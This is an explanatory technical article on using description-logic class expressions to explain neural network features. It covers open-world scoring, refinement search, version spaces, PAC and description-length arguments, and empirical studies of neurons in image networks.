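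An interpretation $\mathcal{I}$ gives each class a set of members and each role a set of pairs. These sets determine the extensions of longer expressions. For example, $(C\sqcap D)^{\mathcal{I}}=C^{\mathcal{I}}\cap D^{\mathcal{I}}$, and $(\exists r.C)^{\mathcal{I}}$ contains every $x$ that stands in the relation $r$ to some member of $C$. A model of $\mathcal{K}$ is an interpretation in which every statement in $\mathcal{K}$ is true, so it describes one way things could be if the knowledge base is correct. $\mathcal{K}$ entails that $a$ is a $C$, written $\mathcal{K}\models C(a)$, when $a$ belongs to $C$ in every model. Programs called reasoners work out what a knowledge base entails.

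### The learning problem

Kamdem Teyou, Demir and Ngonga Ngomo (2026), in *Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning*, give the standard statement of the problem. Given a knowledge base, a set $E^+$ of positive examples and a set $E^-$ of negative ones, find a class expression $H$ such that

$$\mathcal{K}\models H(e)\ \text{ for all } e\in E^+, \qquad \mathcal{K}\not\models H(e)\ \text{ for all } e\in E^-.$$

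To explain a feature, a researcher can use the inputs that activate it as positive examples and those that don't as negative ones. Sarker and Hitzler designed the algorithm in *Efficient Concept Induction for Description Logics* (2018) partly for this purpose, because existing software could take over two hours on a problem that researchers would need to solve thousands of times.

Often no expression separates the examples perfectly, so the program returns the expression with the best score. Even an expression with a perfect score can be worthless, because if the language allows classes that name individuals, the expression can simply list the positive examples. Heindorf, Blübaum and colleagues (2022) point out in *EvoLearner* that such a solution might not generalise to new data. This kind of list resembles the "grue"-like labels that fit a probing dataset by mentioning the dataset itself.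 $\mathcal{ALC}$ cannot name individuals inside a class expression, but a long series of detailed descriptions joined by "or" can come close to a list.

A description can meet the condition on negative examples merely because the knowledge base is missing facts. Suppose a bedroom is a negative example and the knowledge base contains no information about what is in it. Then $\mathcal{K}$ does not entail that the bedroom contains a stove, so "contains a stove" counts as excluding it. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Separability of Incomplete Data under Ontologies*, call this weak separation. Strong separation requires $\mathcal{K}\models\neg H(e)$ for each negative example, so "contains a stove" would fail unless the knowledge base ruled out a stove in the bedroom.

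Either version can be hard to solve. For $\mathcal{ALCI}$, which adds reversed roles such as "is contained in", deciding whether a strongly separating expression exists takes exponential time in the worst case. For a richer logic with two variables, Jung and colleagues prove that weak separability is undecidable, so no program can both always stop and find a solution whenever one exists. Limiting the vocabulary does not necessarily help. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2021) shows that for $\mathcal{ALCO}$, which can name individuals, deciding weak separability takes triply exponential time in the worst case.

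### Scoring when facts are missing

*Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ* gives a small example. A knowledge base lists Bob, Paul and Ani as persons and records that Ani knows Joe, but it does not specify what Joe is, so a reasoner cannot infer that Joe is a person. Joe then counts as not a person under the closed-world assumption, which is usual in databases, but as undecided under the open-world assumption, which is usual for ontologies. Adding an axiom that only persons can be known would let the reasoner infer that Joe is a person.

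Many programs that learn class expressions score them under a closed-world assumption, which treats unrecorded facts as false. Heindorf and colleagues first run a reasoner to find the members of each named class and the relations between them, then evaluate longer expressions with set operations on the results. This is fast, and it gives every example a yes or a no, so the program can compute accuracy or F1.

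d'Amato, Fanizzi and Esposito (2008), in *Query Answering and Ontology Population*, use three verdicts instead: +1 for membership, −1 for non-membership and 0 for undecided. They wanted to compare the verdicts of a classifier with those of a reasoner, and defined four rates, each a share of all individuals:

- The match rate counts individuals on which the two verdicts are the same.
- The omission error rate counts those that the classifier leaves undecided and the reasoner does not.
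- The commission error rate counts those on which one verdict is +1 and the other is −1.
- The induction rate counts those that the reasoner leaves undecided and the classifier does not.

These cover all nine combinations of verdicts, so the rates add up to 1. To score an explanation in the same way, one can put the feature in the reasoner's place, with +1 for a strong activation, −1 for zero and 0 for a weak activation in between. The explanation takes the classifier's place, and its verdict is whatever the knowledge base entails. Here are ten rooms, a feature that fires strongly on kitchens, and the explanation "contains a sink":

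| Rooms | Feature | What the knowledge base holds about sinks | Explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 kitchens | +1 | a sink in each | +1 | match |
| 1 kitchen | +1 | nothing | 0 | omission |
| 2 corridors | −1 | an axiom that corridors have no sinks | −1 | match |
| 1 bathroom | −1 | a sink | +1 | commission |
| 1 bedroom | −1 | nothing | 0 | omission |
| 1 laundry room | 0 | a sink | +1 | induction |
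| 1 dining room | 0 | nothing | 0 | match |

The match rate is 0.6, the omission rate 0.2, and the commission and induction rates 0.1 each. A closed-world score needs a yes or no for every room. If weak activations count as silence and unrecorded sinks as absent, the explanation has an accuracy of 0.7 and an F1 of 0.67. But nobody has recorded whether three of the rooms have a sink, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8. The four rates keep this uncertainty separate from the bathroom, which is real evidence against the explanation.

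The match rate can also mislead, because it can be high even when a classifier misses most of the individuals it should find. d'Amato and colleagues tested their classifier on six ontologies with 20 random queries each. On an ontology of New Testament names, the version that gave more weight to informative classes had an average match rate of 97.5% and a commission rate of only 0.6%, but its average recall was 40.1%. For a typical query, the individuals it missed must have been a small share of the 676 in the ontology. For the same reason, accuracy is a poor score for features that rarely fire, and in both cases the remedy is to report errors on the positive examples separately.

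The researchers introduced the rates because precision counts an answer as wrong whenever the reasoner cannot confirm it, even if a person would judge it correct. They regard such answers as suggestions for an ontology engineer to check. The choice between open and closed scoring can also affect which program scores best. In *Class Expression induction as Concept Space Exploration*, Rizzo, Fanizzi and d'Amato (2020) report that their programs outperformed a popular rival program on problems with open-world semantics but performed about as well on closed-world benchmarks.

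In ontology learning, negative examples are often the hardest thing to obtain. Under the open-world assumption, they should be individuals known to fall outside the class, and d'Amato, Fanizzi and Esposito (2009), in *Inductive Learning for the Semantic Web*, consider it unrealistic to expect experts to label them across the Web. Negative examples are easier to obtain for a network feature because the network gives an activation for every input. The only facts that may be missing are whether the explanation applies to a given input.

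### "Kitchen" and "room containing a stove"

Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 40 photographs of rooms, and that two explanations apply to exactly those 20:

$$E_1=\text{Kitchen}, \qquad E_2=\text{Room}\sqcap\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$$

If the knowledge base determines whether each photograph fits each explanation, the two explanations tie on accuracy, F1 and all four open-world rates. When candidates are equally accurate, Sarker and Hitzler's algorithm keeps the one with fewer class names. That rule would favour "kitchen", which uses one class name while the other explanation uses two, but only because the ontology happens to include a name for kitchens.

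The ontology's axioms are more informative. Jung and colleagues define two class expressions $C$ and $D$ as equivalent with respect to an ontology $\mathcal{O}$ if

$$\mathcal{O}\models C\sqsubseteq D \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{O}\models D\sqsubseteq C,$$

which means that they have the same extension in every model of $\mathcal{O}$. Deciding whether one class must include another is among the main tasks of a reasoner, according to *Completing and Debugging Ontologies* (2019), so a researcher can check for equivalence with two queries. There are three possible situations:

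| Background knowledge | Extensions of $E_1$ and $E_2$ | Agreement on the 40 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| an axiom that defines a kitchen as a room containing a stove | the same in every model | guaranteed |
| no axiom connecting kitchens with stoves | the same in some models, different in others | possibly accidental |
| a fact about a 41st room, which contains a stove but is not a kitchen | different in every model | accidental |

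The 40 photographs and the scores are the same in all three cases. If the ontology guarantees that the explanations agree, and is correct, collecting more photographs of rooms won't help, because no room could separate them. If the ontology leaves open whether they always agree, the researcher has to look for an input that separates them. In the third case, the knowledge base already contains a room that does, perhaps a studio flat. Description logic can't directly state that two explanations can differ, but this one recorded room proves it, and the researcher only needs to run a photograph of it through the network.

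Many ontologies will contain only half of the definition, such as an axiom that every kitchen is a room with a stove, but not the converse. That axiom rules out kitchens without stoves, so the researcher only needs to look for rooms with stoves that are not kitchens.

Closed-world scoring can give different scores to two explanations that the ontology treats as equivalent. Suppose the ontology defines a kitchen as a room containing a stove, and an annotator labels a photograph "kitchen" but does not mark the stove because a door hides it. A reasoner infers that the room contains a stove, so both "kitchen" and "room containing a stove" apply. A program that counts only marked stoves applies just the first.

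### Mistakes in the ontology

A reasoner's answer depends entirely on the axioms, so a single wrong axiom can hide a real difference. *The Arabic Ontology* (Jarrar, 2022) lists errors in WordNet, a database of English words that people often use as if it were an ontology. WordNet treats "imaginary number" and "complex number" as synonyms, although imaginary numbers are a special case of complex numbers. If an ontology copied this error, a reasoner would report that the two are equivalent. A researcher choosing between them as labels for a feature might then stop testing, even though $3+2i$ is complex but not imaginary. WordNet also makes the reverse mistake by defining the Morning Star and the Evening Star as different stars, when both are usually the planet Venus.

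Contradictions are a worse problem because, under the usual rules of reasoning, they make any two descriptions equivalent. A contradictory knowledge base has no models, so every statement is vacuously true in all of them. Real knowledge bases contain contradictions, especially large ones built automatically. Before relying on an equivalence, a researcher should therefore check that the knowledge base is consistent and use a reasoner to find which axioms the result depends on.

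### Measuring how similar two descriptions are

Sometimes researchers want to know how close two descriptions are, not only whether they are equivalent. A simple method is to count shared instances. If $C$ and $D$ stand for the sets of known individuals that each description covers, their similarity is

$$\text{sim}(C,D)=\frac{|C\cap D|}{|C\cup D|},$$

which is IoU with a second description in place of the feature. Another method compares the logical structure of the expressions, part by part. The two can give opposite answers:

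| Pair of descriptions | Shared instances | Structure as written |
|---|---|---|
| "kitchen" and "room containing a stove", on the 40 photographs | identical | very different |
| $\neg\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ and $\forall\text{contains}.\neg\text{Stove}$ | identical | different |
| $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ and $\forall\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ | little overlap | nearly identical |

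Both expressions in the middle pair mean "contains no stove", and they are equivalent under any ontology. Structural measures handle such cases by first rewriting every expression in a standard form. d'Amato and colleagues say that measures that depend on this rewriting scale poorly to the languages people use for real ontologies.

Their own measure compares individuals instead of descriptions. It takes a committee of $m$ class expressions and looks at whether two individuals $a$ and $b$ get the same verdicts. In the simplest version,

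$$d(a,b)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\delta_i(a,b),$$

where $\delta_i$ is 0 if the knowledge base entails the same definite verdict for both, 1 if it entails opposite verdicts, and ½ otherwise. Take the committee "kitchen", "contains a stove" and "contains a bed". If two rooms are both kitchens, only one has a recorded stove while the other is undecided, and one has a bed while the other certainly has none, their distance is $(0+½+1)/3=0.5$. By this definition a room is even at some distance from itself if any of the three verdicts is undecided.

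d'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that two different individuals can be at distance zero if no committee member separates them. Rival explanations have the same problem with the roles reversed, since no tested input separates them. Counting shared instances will always give such rivals a perfect similarity. Structural measures will usually report a difference, but they may do the same for two harmless rewordings. For deciding whether agreement is accidental, neither can replace the check for equivalence.

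### Concepts as functions

A count of shared instances covers only the way things are. In *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, Guarino (1998) wanted a definition of a concept that also covers the ways things could be. Jarrar gives a version of it. Let $D$ be a set of individuals and $W$ a set of possible states of affairs. A concept $c$ is then a function

$$c^{\mathcal{I}}: W\to 2^{D},$$

which gives, for each state of affairs, the set of individuals that fall under the concept. Suppose that in the actual state $w_1$ there are two kitchens, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each with a stove, and that $w_2$ is the same except that someone has removed the stove from $r_2$. "Kitchen" has the extension $\{r_1,r_2\}$ in both states. "Room containing a stove" has it in $w_1$, but in $w_2$ its extension is $\{r_1\}$. The two are therefore different concepts even if every kitchen in the world has a stove.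 An earlier definition, which Guarino rejected, considered only one state of affairs and would have treated them as the same.

This is close to Carnap's account of intension and, like it, cannot tell "triangular" from "trilateral".

The definition depends on which states belong to $W$. An ontology's axioms can be read as an attempt to describe that set, since each model is a state the axioms permit. Guarino and two colleagues later developed a similar idea into a widely cited definition of "ontology", under which an ontology's models should match the intended ones as closely as possible. Neuhaus, in *On the Definition of 'Ontology'*, argues that this definition has absurd consequences and relies on implausible assumptions about how people conceptualise the world. The equivalence check does not depend on who is right, because it uses only the models the axioms permit.

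Those models may still be the wrong ones for a neural network. An ontology of animals could reasonably include an axiom that creatures with hearts are exactly the creatures with kidneys. A reasoner would then treat Quine's two phrases as equivalent, just as it would treat "bachelor" and "unmarried man", because description logic uses the same symbol for definitions and facts of biology. But a language model can still receive a text that fits only one of Quine's phrases. Similarly, if "kitchen" means a room with a stove, editing the stove out of a photograph makes both explanations stop applying. If the axiom only records how people furnish kitchens, the edited photograph still shows a kitchen, and only one explanation applies.

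## How search chooses among descriptions that fit equally well

A reasoner can check whether "kitchen" and "room containing a stove" are equivalent, but only after both have been proposed. A program that learns class expressions may report just one. The result depends on the order in which the program generates candidates and how it scores them, and neither is evidence about the feature.

### A search from the top down

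Most of these programs rely on a refinement operator, a rule that takes one class expression and produces others that are more specific (a downward operator) or more general (an upward operator). A downward operator $\rho$ gives, for each expression $C$, a set $\rho(C)$ such that

$$D\in\rho(C)\ \Rightarrow\ D\sqsubseteq C,$$

so everything that $D$ covers, $C$ covers too. This saves a lot of work. If an expression misses a positive example, everything more specific misses it as well, and the program can drop the whole branch.

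Lehmann and Hitzler (2010), in *Concept learning in description logics using refinement operators*, describe a search of this kind:

1. Start with $\top$, the class of everything.
2. Apply the operator to get more specific expressions.
3. Score each one by how well it separates the positive examples from the negative ones.
4. Take the expression with the highest score and specialise it in turn.
5. Stop when some expression makes few enough errors.

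They score an expression $C$ with parent $C'$ as

$$\text{score}=\text{acc}(C)+0.5\,[\text{acc}(C)-\text{acc}(C')]-0.02\,n.$$

The length of an expression is the number of names, quantifiers and connectives in it, so $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ has length 3. The program has explored the refinements of $C$ up to length $n$. The value of $n$ starts at one less than the length of $C$ and rises by one each time the program expands $C$.

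Suppose a feature fires on 20 of 40 photographs of rooms. Those 20 all show a stove, a fridge and a sink. Ten of the others show only a sink, and the knowledge base records nothing in the remaining ten. The ontology has the classes Stove, Fridge and Sink and the role "contains". To keep the run short, the search uses only "and" and "some" and treats unrecorded objects as absent.

| Expression specialised | New expression | Accuracy | Score |
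|---|---|---|---|
| $\top$ | Stove, Fridge, Sink | dropped, since no room is a stove, fridge or sink | |
| $\top$, up to length 3 | $\exists\text{contains}.\top$ | 0.75 | 0.835 |
| $\exists\text{contains}.\top$ | $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Fridge}$ | 1 | 1.085 |
| | $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Sink}$ | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ | 1 | 1.085 |

The search ends with two perfect expressions that have the same length, the same parent and the same score. A program that reports only one of them will probably report the one it generated first, perhaps because "Fridge" comes before "Stove" in the alphabet. A garage with a fridge but no stove would distinguish them.

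If we add a class Kitchen to the ontology and record that the 20 rooms are kitchens, the search finds "Kitchen" in the first step, with perfect accuracy, and stops. The program returns it because it is the shortest description, and never generates the other two, so the user doesn't learn that they exist. Lehmann and Hitzler prove that if a correct expression exists, their algorithm will stop and return a correct one, but the proof doesn't determine which.

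### What an operator can guarantee

Lehmann and Hitzler examine several properties that one would like an operator to have:

- It is finite if each expression has only finitely many refinements.
- It is complete if, starting from any expression, repeated steps can reach every more specific one, or at least an equivalent of it. Weak completeness requires this only for searches that start from $\top$.
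- It is proper if every step leads to a strictly more specific expression, never to a rewording.
- It is non-redundant if there is only one route to each expression, ignoring the order of terms.

For someone worried about rivals, weak completeness matters most. Without it, some rivals can never turn up, however long the search runs.

An ideal operator would be finite, complete and proper, but Lehmann and Hitzler prove that none exists for $\mathcal{ALC}$ or for the richer logics behind OWL, the standard ontology language of the Web. Suppose there were one. It would give $\top$ finitely many refinements, each of which looks only a limited number of steps along a role $r$. Choose $n$ larger than all of those limits and consider

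$$C=\neg\exists r^{n}.\top\ \sqcup\ \exists r^{n+1}.\top,$$

which says that the longest chain of $r$-steps from here is not exactly $n$ steps long. This is more specific than $\top$. But no expression that looks fewer than $n$ steps ahead lies between the two, so none of the refinements of $\top$ can lead to $C$.

Under a mild technical condition, these are the largest combinations that are possible:

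| Weakly complete | Complete | Finite | Proper | Non-redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is useless and easy to achieve, since an operator that maps every expression straight to the empty class has all three properties. Lehmann and Hitzler chose the second row. They handle the infinite number of refinements by using $n$ to generate them one length at a time, and they remove duplicates with a check that typically takes about 1% of the running time. *Neural Class Expression Synthesis* (Kouagou and Demir, 2023) describes operators that are weakly complete, finite and proper as the most used, but the result above rules out that combination for $\mathcal{ALC}$.

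### How much an extra symbol costs

DL-Learner, the software that implements this work, contains several search algorithms. One of them, OCEL, uses the weights 0.5 and 0.02 by default. Its successor CELOE is meant for people who are editing an ontology and want suggestions they can read. Lehmann's code for it computes

$$\text{score}=\text{acc}(C)+0.3\,[\text{acc}(C)-\text{acc}(C')]-0.1\,(n-1)-0.0001\,k,$$

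where $k$ is the number of refinements the expression already has. (The starting expression $\top$ has no parent, so it gets a flat bonus of 0.1 instead of the reward for gain.)

CELOE's scoring rule penalizes length much more heavily than OCEL's. If a refinement raises accuracy by $\Delta$, its score rises by $1.3\Delta$ in CELOE and by $1.5\Delta$ in OCEL, leaving aside any bonus the parent had. Each extra symbol lowers the score by 0.1 in CELOE and by 0.02 in OCEL. With 40 photographs, an extra symbol must therefore correct at least four classifications to raise the score in CELOE, but only one in OCEL. CELOE is deliberately biased towards short expressions. According to *Class expression learning for ontology engineering* (2011), it is less likely to produce long expressions but almost certain to find any suitable short one.

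ECII, the algorithm by Sarker and Hitzler, calls a reasoner once and then assembles expressions from parts instead of using a refinement operator. For each role, it first builds small pieces such as "appliance but not fridge", with at most three class names by default, and keeps the 50 most accurate. Then it joins pieces with "or" and selects again. At both stages, it breaks ties in favor of fewer class names. A piece that loses a tie for fiftieth place is discarded, so ECII never builds any expression that would have contained it. Beam search, which researchers use to build formulas for neurons in image networks, discards candidates in a similar way.

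Lehmann and Hitzler cite Occam's razor to justify preferring short expressions, and their experiments partly support this preference. On a dataset about moral reasoning, an older program called YinYang learned expressions that averaged 69 in length and classified 50% of held-out examples correctly. Their own search produced expressions of length 8 and classified 97.8% correctly. But on one problem about poker hands, YinYang's expressions averaged 43 in length and made no mistakes. On another poker problem, a variant of Lehmann and Hitzler's search with closed-world reasoning stopped early in one of the five test rounds, because it had found an expression that was shorter than the correct one and fitted all the training examples. That expression misclassified some held-out hands, and average accuracy fell from 100% to 96.2%.

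### The descriptions that a search leaves out

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed keeping every description that fits instead of choosing one. The version space of a set of examples $E$ in a language $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$V(E)=\{H\in\mathcal{L} : H \text{ fits every example in } E\}.$$

A search usually doesn't have to list every description that fits the examples. It can store only the most general and most specific ones, because all the others lie between them. A new positive example eliminates descriptions that are too narrow, so the most specific ones left are more general than before. A new negative example eliminates descriptions that are too broad, so the most general ones left are more specific.

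In the run above, before the ontology had a class for kitchens, the version space had six members, not counting rewordings. The most general were "contains a stove" and "contains a fridge". The most specific was "contains a stove, a fridge and a sink". Between them lay "stove and fridge", "stove and sink" and "fridge and sink". The members disagree about many new photographs:

| The new photograph shows | Members that apply |
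|---|---|
| a stove, a fridge and a sink | 6 |
| a stove and a fridge | 3 |
| a stove and a sink | 2 |
| a fridge | 1 |
| a sink | 0 |

Assuming that one of the six descriptions is correct, the examples determine the answer only in the first and last rows. A program that returns "contains a fridge" will predict that the feature fires on a garage with a fridge as firmly as it predicts that the feature fires on a fully equipped kitchen. The other five descriptions in the version space predict that the feature won't fire on the garage. Someone who sees only the returned description can't tell which of its predictions follow from the examples and which depend on the description the search happened to pick.

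Version spaces are less helpful in a richer language. If the language includes "or" and "not", the most specific member may be close to a list of the positive examples and the most general one close to a list of exceptions, so nearly every new input falls between the boundaries. A practical compromise is to report several good expressions. Ontolearn, a Python library with its own version of CELOE, returns up to ten by default, and a reasoner can then remove any that are rewordings of others. The list contains only expressions the search generated, but longer searches are becoming more practical. Kamdem Teyou and colleagues store the instances of expressions the program has already checked and reuse them when checking more specific expressions, which cuts learning time by up to a factor of ten.

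### Why short descriptions can generalise

Choosing one member might be harmless if it did well on new inputs anyway. The theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, asks when a learner can promise this. Suppose examples come at random from a distribution $P$, and an unknown target description $T$ determines which are positive. The error of a description $H$ is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new example:

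$$\text{error}(H)=\Pr_{x\sim P}\,[H(x)\neq T(x)].$$

An algorithm is a PAC learner if, for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ between 0 and 1, some number $m$ of examples is enough for it to return, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a description with error at most $\varepsilon$. The same $m$ must work for every distribution and every target of a given size. The learner is sample-efficient if $m$ grows at most polynomially in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the sizes of the target, the vocabulary, the ontology and the examples.

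A short calculation shows why length matters. If a description has an error above $\varepsilon$, it fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m\le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. With $v$ symbols, counting a blank, there are at most $v^s$ descriptions of length up to $s$. The probability that any bad one among them fits all the examples is therefore at most $v^s e^{-\varepsilon m}$, which is no more than $\delta$ if

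$$m\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(s\ln v+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

If descriptions are written in an alphabet of 100 symbols, 169 examples are enough to be 95% confident that any description of length 3 that fits them all has an error of at most 10%. For length 30, 1,412 examples are enough. Fewer examples are enough for shorter descriptions because there are fewer such descriptions that could fit by luck, not because they are inherently more likely to be true.

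ten Cate, Funk and colleagues (2023), in *SAT-Based PAC Learning of Description Logic Concepts*, turn this into an algorithm called bounded fitting. It looks for a fitting expression of length 1, then 2, then 3, and returns the first it finds. For any description logic, this is a sample-efficient PAC learner, and the number of examples it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the target.

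Ten Cate and colleagues prove that some other natural preferences are not sample-efficient for $\mathcal{EL}$, a small description logic with "and" and "some" but no "or", "not" or "only". An algorithm is not sample-efficient if it always returns the most specific fit, the most general fit, or a fit with the least nesting of "some". Least nesting is also a kind of simplicity, so a preference for simple descriptions does not guarantee sample efficiency unless it uses the right measure of simplicity.

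### Two searches that differ only in their operator

The same paper contains a result about refinement search itself. It compares two operators for $\mathcal{EL}$ without an ontology. Write $|q|$ for the length of an expression $q$. The first operator produces every strictly more specific expression up to about twice that length:

$$\rho_1(q)=\{\,p : p\sqsubseteq q,\ q\not\sqsubseteq p,\ |p|\le 2|q|+1\,\}.$$

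The second, $\rho_2$, keeps only the members of $\rho_1(q)$ that are immediate neighbours of $q$, with no other expression strictly between them and $q$. Both operators are ideal, meaning finite, complete and proper, which is possible in this small logic. These properties therefore give no reason to prefer either one.

The algorithms $\mathfrak{A}_1$ and $\mathfrak{A}_2$ run the same breadth-first search with these operators. Each begins with $\top$ and keeps a set of candidates that cover all the positive examples. If some candidates also exclude all the negative examples, the algorithm returns the shortest of them. Otherwise, it replaces the candidates with those of their refinements that still cover every positive example, and repeats. The theorem is that $\mathfrak{A}_1$ is a sample-efficient PAC learning algorithm and $\mathfrak{A}_2$ is not.

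The reason is the size of the steps. With $\rho_1$, candidates can roughly double in length each round, so the search can reach a target of length $s$ in about $\log_2 s$ rounds, before any candidate has become much longer than the target. With $\rho_2$, the search makes the smallest possible specialisation at each step, and it returns the most general fit whenever one exists.

The proof that most general fits generalise badly uses an example that one can picture as a building. The target is "a place from which one can walk through 20 rooms in a row, each heated and lit". Weaker descriptions require only one of the two properties in each room, and there are $2^{20}$ of these, just over a million. For each weaker description $q$, there is a negative example that satisfies every expression in the language except those that imply $q$. Suppose the learner sees 1,000 of these examples, drawn at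 random. The most general expression that excludes them joins the corresponding weaker descriptions with "and". It fits the training data perfectly but wrongly accepts every negative example the learner has not seen, which is at least 99.9% of them. An expression about as long as the target is too short to exclude 1,000 examples one at a time, so it has to capture something they have in common.

Both algorithms fit every training example, so fit cannot explain why one generalises and the other doesn't. The difference comes from the search's bias, which here is a rule about which expressions to try next. Working programs use more complicated rules, and ten Cate and colleagues don't claim that any of these programs behaves like $\mathfrak{A}_2$. In their own test, DL-Learner's program for $\mathcal{EL}$ did about as well on held-out data as bounded fitting. Its median accuracy rose from 0.77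 with five examples to 0.98 with 75, while bounded fitting's rose from 0.80 to 0.98. They suspect that the program did this well because it prefers short expressions.

Even a PAC guarantee doesn't show which of two competing descriptions is correct. Suppose the target is "kitchen" and the allowed error, $\varepsilon$, is 0.01. If "contains a stove" disagrees with "kitchen" on fewer than one photograph in 100, either answer counts as a success. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples and that the language contains an exactly correct description. The second assumption may be false for a neural network's feature, because the ontology may not be able to express anything that matches it.

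### Paying for length in bits

The penalties of 0.1 and 0.02 are settings that a programmer chose. Minimum description length, a principle that Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978, derives the price of length instead. Imagine that a colleague already has the photographs and the ontology, and a researcher wants to tell them which photographs activate the feature. The researcher can send a description $H$ followed by a list of its mistakes. The best description is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

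$$\min_H\ \big[\,L(H)+L(E\mid H)\,\big].$$

With 128 symbols to choose from, each symbol takes 7 bits, so $L(H)=7\,|H|$. For $N$ examples and $k$ mistakes, one way to send the corrections takes $L(E\mid H)=\log_2(N+1)+\log_2\binom{N}{k}$ bits: first how many mistakes there are, then which ones. For the 40 photographs, this gives:

| Description | Length | Mistakes | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
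| $\top$ | 1 | 20 | 49.4 |
| $\exists\text{contains}.\top$ | 3 | 10 | 56.0 |
| $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}$ | 3 | 0 | 26.4 |
| $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Fridge}$ | 3 | 0 | 26.4 |
| $\exists\text{contains}.\text{Stove}\sqcap\exists\text{contains}.\text{Fridge}$ | 7 | 0 | 54.4 |
| Kitchen, if the ontology has this class | 1 | 0 | 12.4 |

"Contains a stove and a fridge" makes no mistakes, but it scores worse than $\top$, which gives no information about the feature, because forty examples are too few to justify its seven symbols. This result is the best argument for counting bits, since an ordinary accuracy score cannot show it.

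The principle still leaves "stove" and "fridge" exactly tied. "Kitchen" beats both by 14 bits, or odds of about 16,000 to 1 if the difference is read as a probability. Those odds arise only because the ontology has a single word for kitchens, so a researcher who doubts that the network shares the ontology's vocabulary should also doubt the odds.

### Large knowledge bases

*Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning* (Zhang, Röder and colleagues, 2025) uses class expressions to explain where question-answering systems succeed. The positive examples are the questions a system answers correctly. The knowledge bases in the study hold between 73 and 156 million facts, too many for the older methods. CELOE could not finish its first refinement of $\top$ in the ten minutes allowed, so it returned only short expressions, of length 1 or 3.

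The program PruneCEL saves time by generating only expressions that cover at least one example. Before it fills a gap in an expression, it queries the database for names that would keep at least one example covered. This restriction means its operator is no longer weakly complete, so it can never reach some rival expressions. To guide the search, it scores each expression by a quality measure such as accuracy or F1, minus 0.01 times the expression's length. Across seven problems, its F1 scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, compared with 0.26 to 0.50 for CELOE.

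The highest of these scores deserves some suspicion. It belongs to an expression of length 107 that describes which 26 of 116 questions one system got right, and it was measured on the same questions the search had learned from. Listing the 26 questions would take about 86 bits. Picking one of the knowledge base's 826 properties takes 9.7 bits, so naming nine properties already takes more bits than the list. By the standard of description length, the expression's good fit is no evidence that it would work on new questions. PruneCEL can build such expressions because, when it finds an exact description of some of the positive examples, it can set those aside, solve the rest separately and combine the results. The length penalty evidently didn't prevent this. For 107 symbols the penalty is 1.07, which is more than the highest possible accuracy, so if PruneCEL had chosen its final answer by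 penalised score, even $\top$ would have scored higher than this expression.

Zhang and colleagues also had ChatGPT translate two of the learned expressions into English, then asked 41 people to use them to predict which questions a system could answer. The majority was right for 16 of 20 questions. All 20 were questions that the expression itself classified correctly, so the survey tested whether people understood the expressions, not whether the expressions were true of new questions. Some of the errors came from the translation. ChatGPT had turned the property "manifestation of" into "something that has a type or form", which applies to different things, so a user can receive a different description from the one the program chose.

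Kouagou and Demir replace the search with a neural network trained to translate sets of positive and negative examples directly into a class expression. Each translation takes about a second on average. The network is also biased towards some expressions, but the bias comes from training, and there is no formula like CELOE's for how much accuracy it would lose to get a shorter expression. To learn which expressions it favours, a researcher would have to give it examples that several expressions fit and see which one it produces.

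## Logical explanations of neurons in image networks

Most attempts to give real neurons logical explanations concern image networks, because people have already labelled the objects in many thousands of photographs and a program can use those labels as its vocabulary. The results show how often a search returns a label that fails on new photographs, and how often several labels fit the same neuron.

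### Object labels for a scene classifier

Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a network to sort photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, kitchen, street and skyscraper. They then explained the 64 neurons of a layer near its output in five steps:

1. They ran 1,370 photographs from ADE20K, a dataset with annotated objects, through the network.
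2. For each neuron, the photographs that reached at least 80% of its highest activation became positive examples, and those that reached at most 20% became negative ones.
3. They matched the annotated objects by name to a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia.
4. ECII, Sarker and Hitzler's program, searched for class expressions, and they kept the one with the highest accuracy.
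5. They searched Google Images for that label and ran the results through the network. If at least 80% of these new photographs activated the neuron, they called the label confirmed.

Fourteen neurons never fired. The labels for the other 50 all had an accuracy above 0.96 on the original photographs, but only 20 were confirmed. The label "paper towels and jar" had an accuracy of 0.999 for neuron 60, yet none of the 87 new photographs activated the neuron. Accuracy is probably misleading here, as it usually is for features that rarely fire, because few photographs come near a neuron's maximum.

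New photographs could also distinguish between labels that scored almost equally on the old ones. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" had an accuracy of 0.994 and "bush" had 0.993. The neuron fired on 89% of the new crosswalk photographs and 48% of those found with the bush label.

For each confirmed label, Dalal and colleagues had held back a fifth of the new photographs for a Mann-Whitney test. This test ranks all the photographs by activation to check whether those found with the label rank higher than those found with other labels. The difference was significant at the 5% level for all 20 labels except "building".

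A neuron's responses to photographs for its own label and for other labels can differ significantly even if it often fires on both. Thirteen of the 20 neurons fired on more than half of the photographs retrieved for other labels. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation" (the strip between two carriageways), fired on 96% of its own photographs and 85% of the others.

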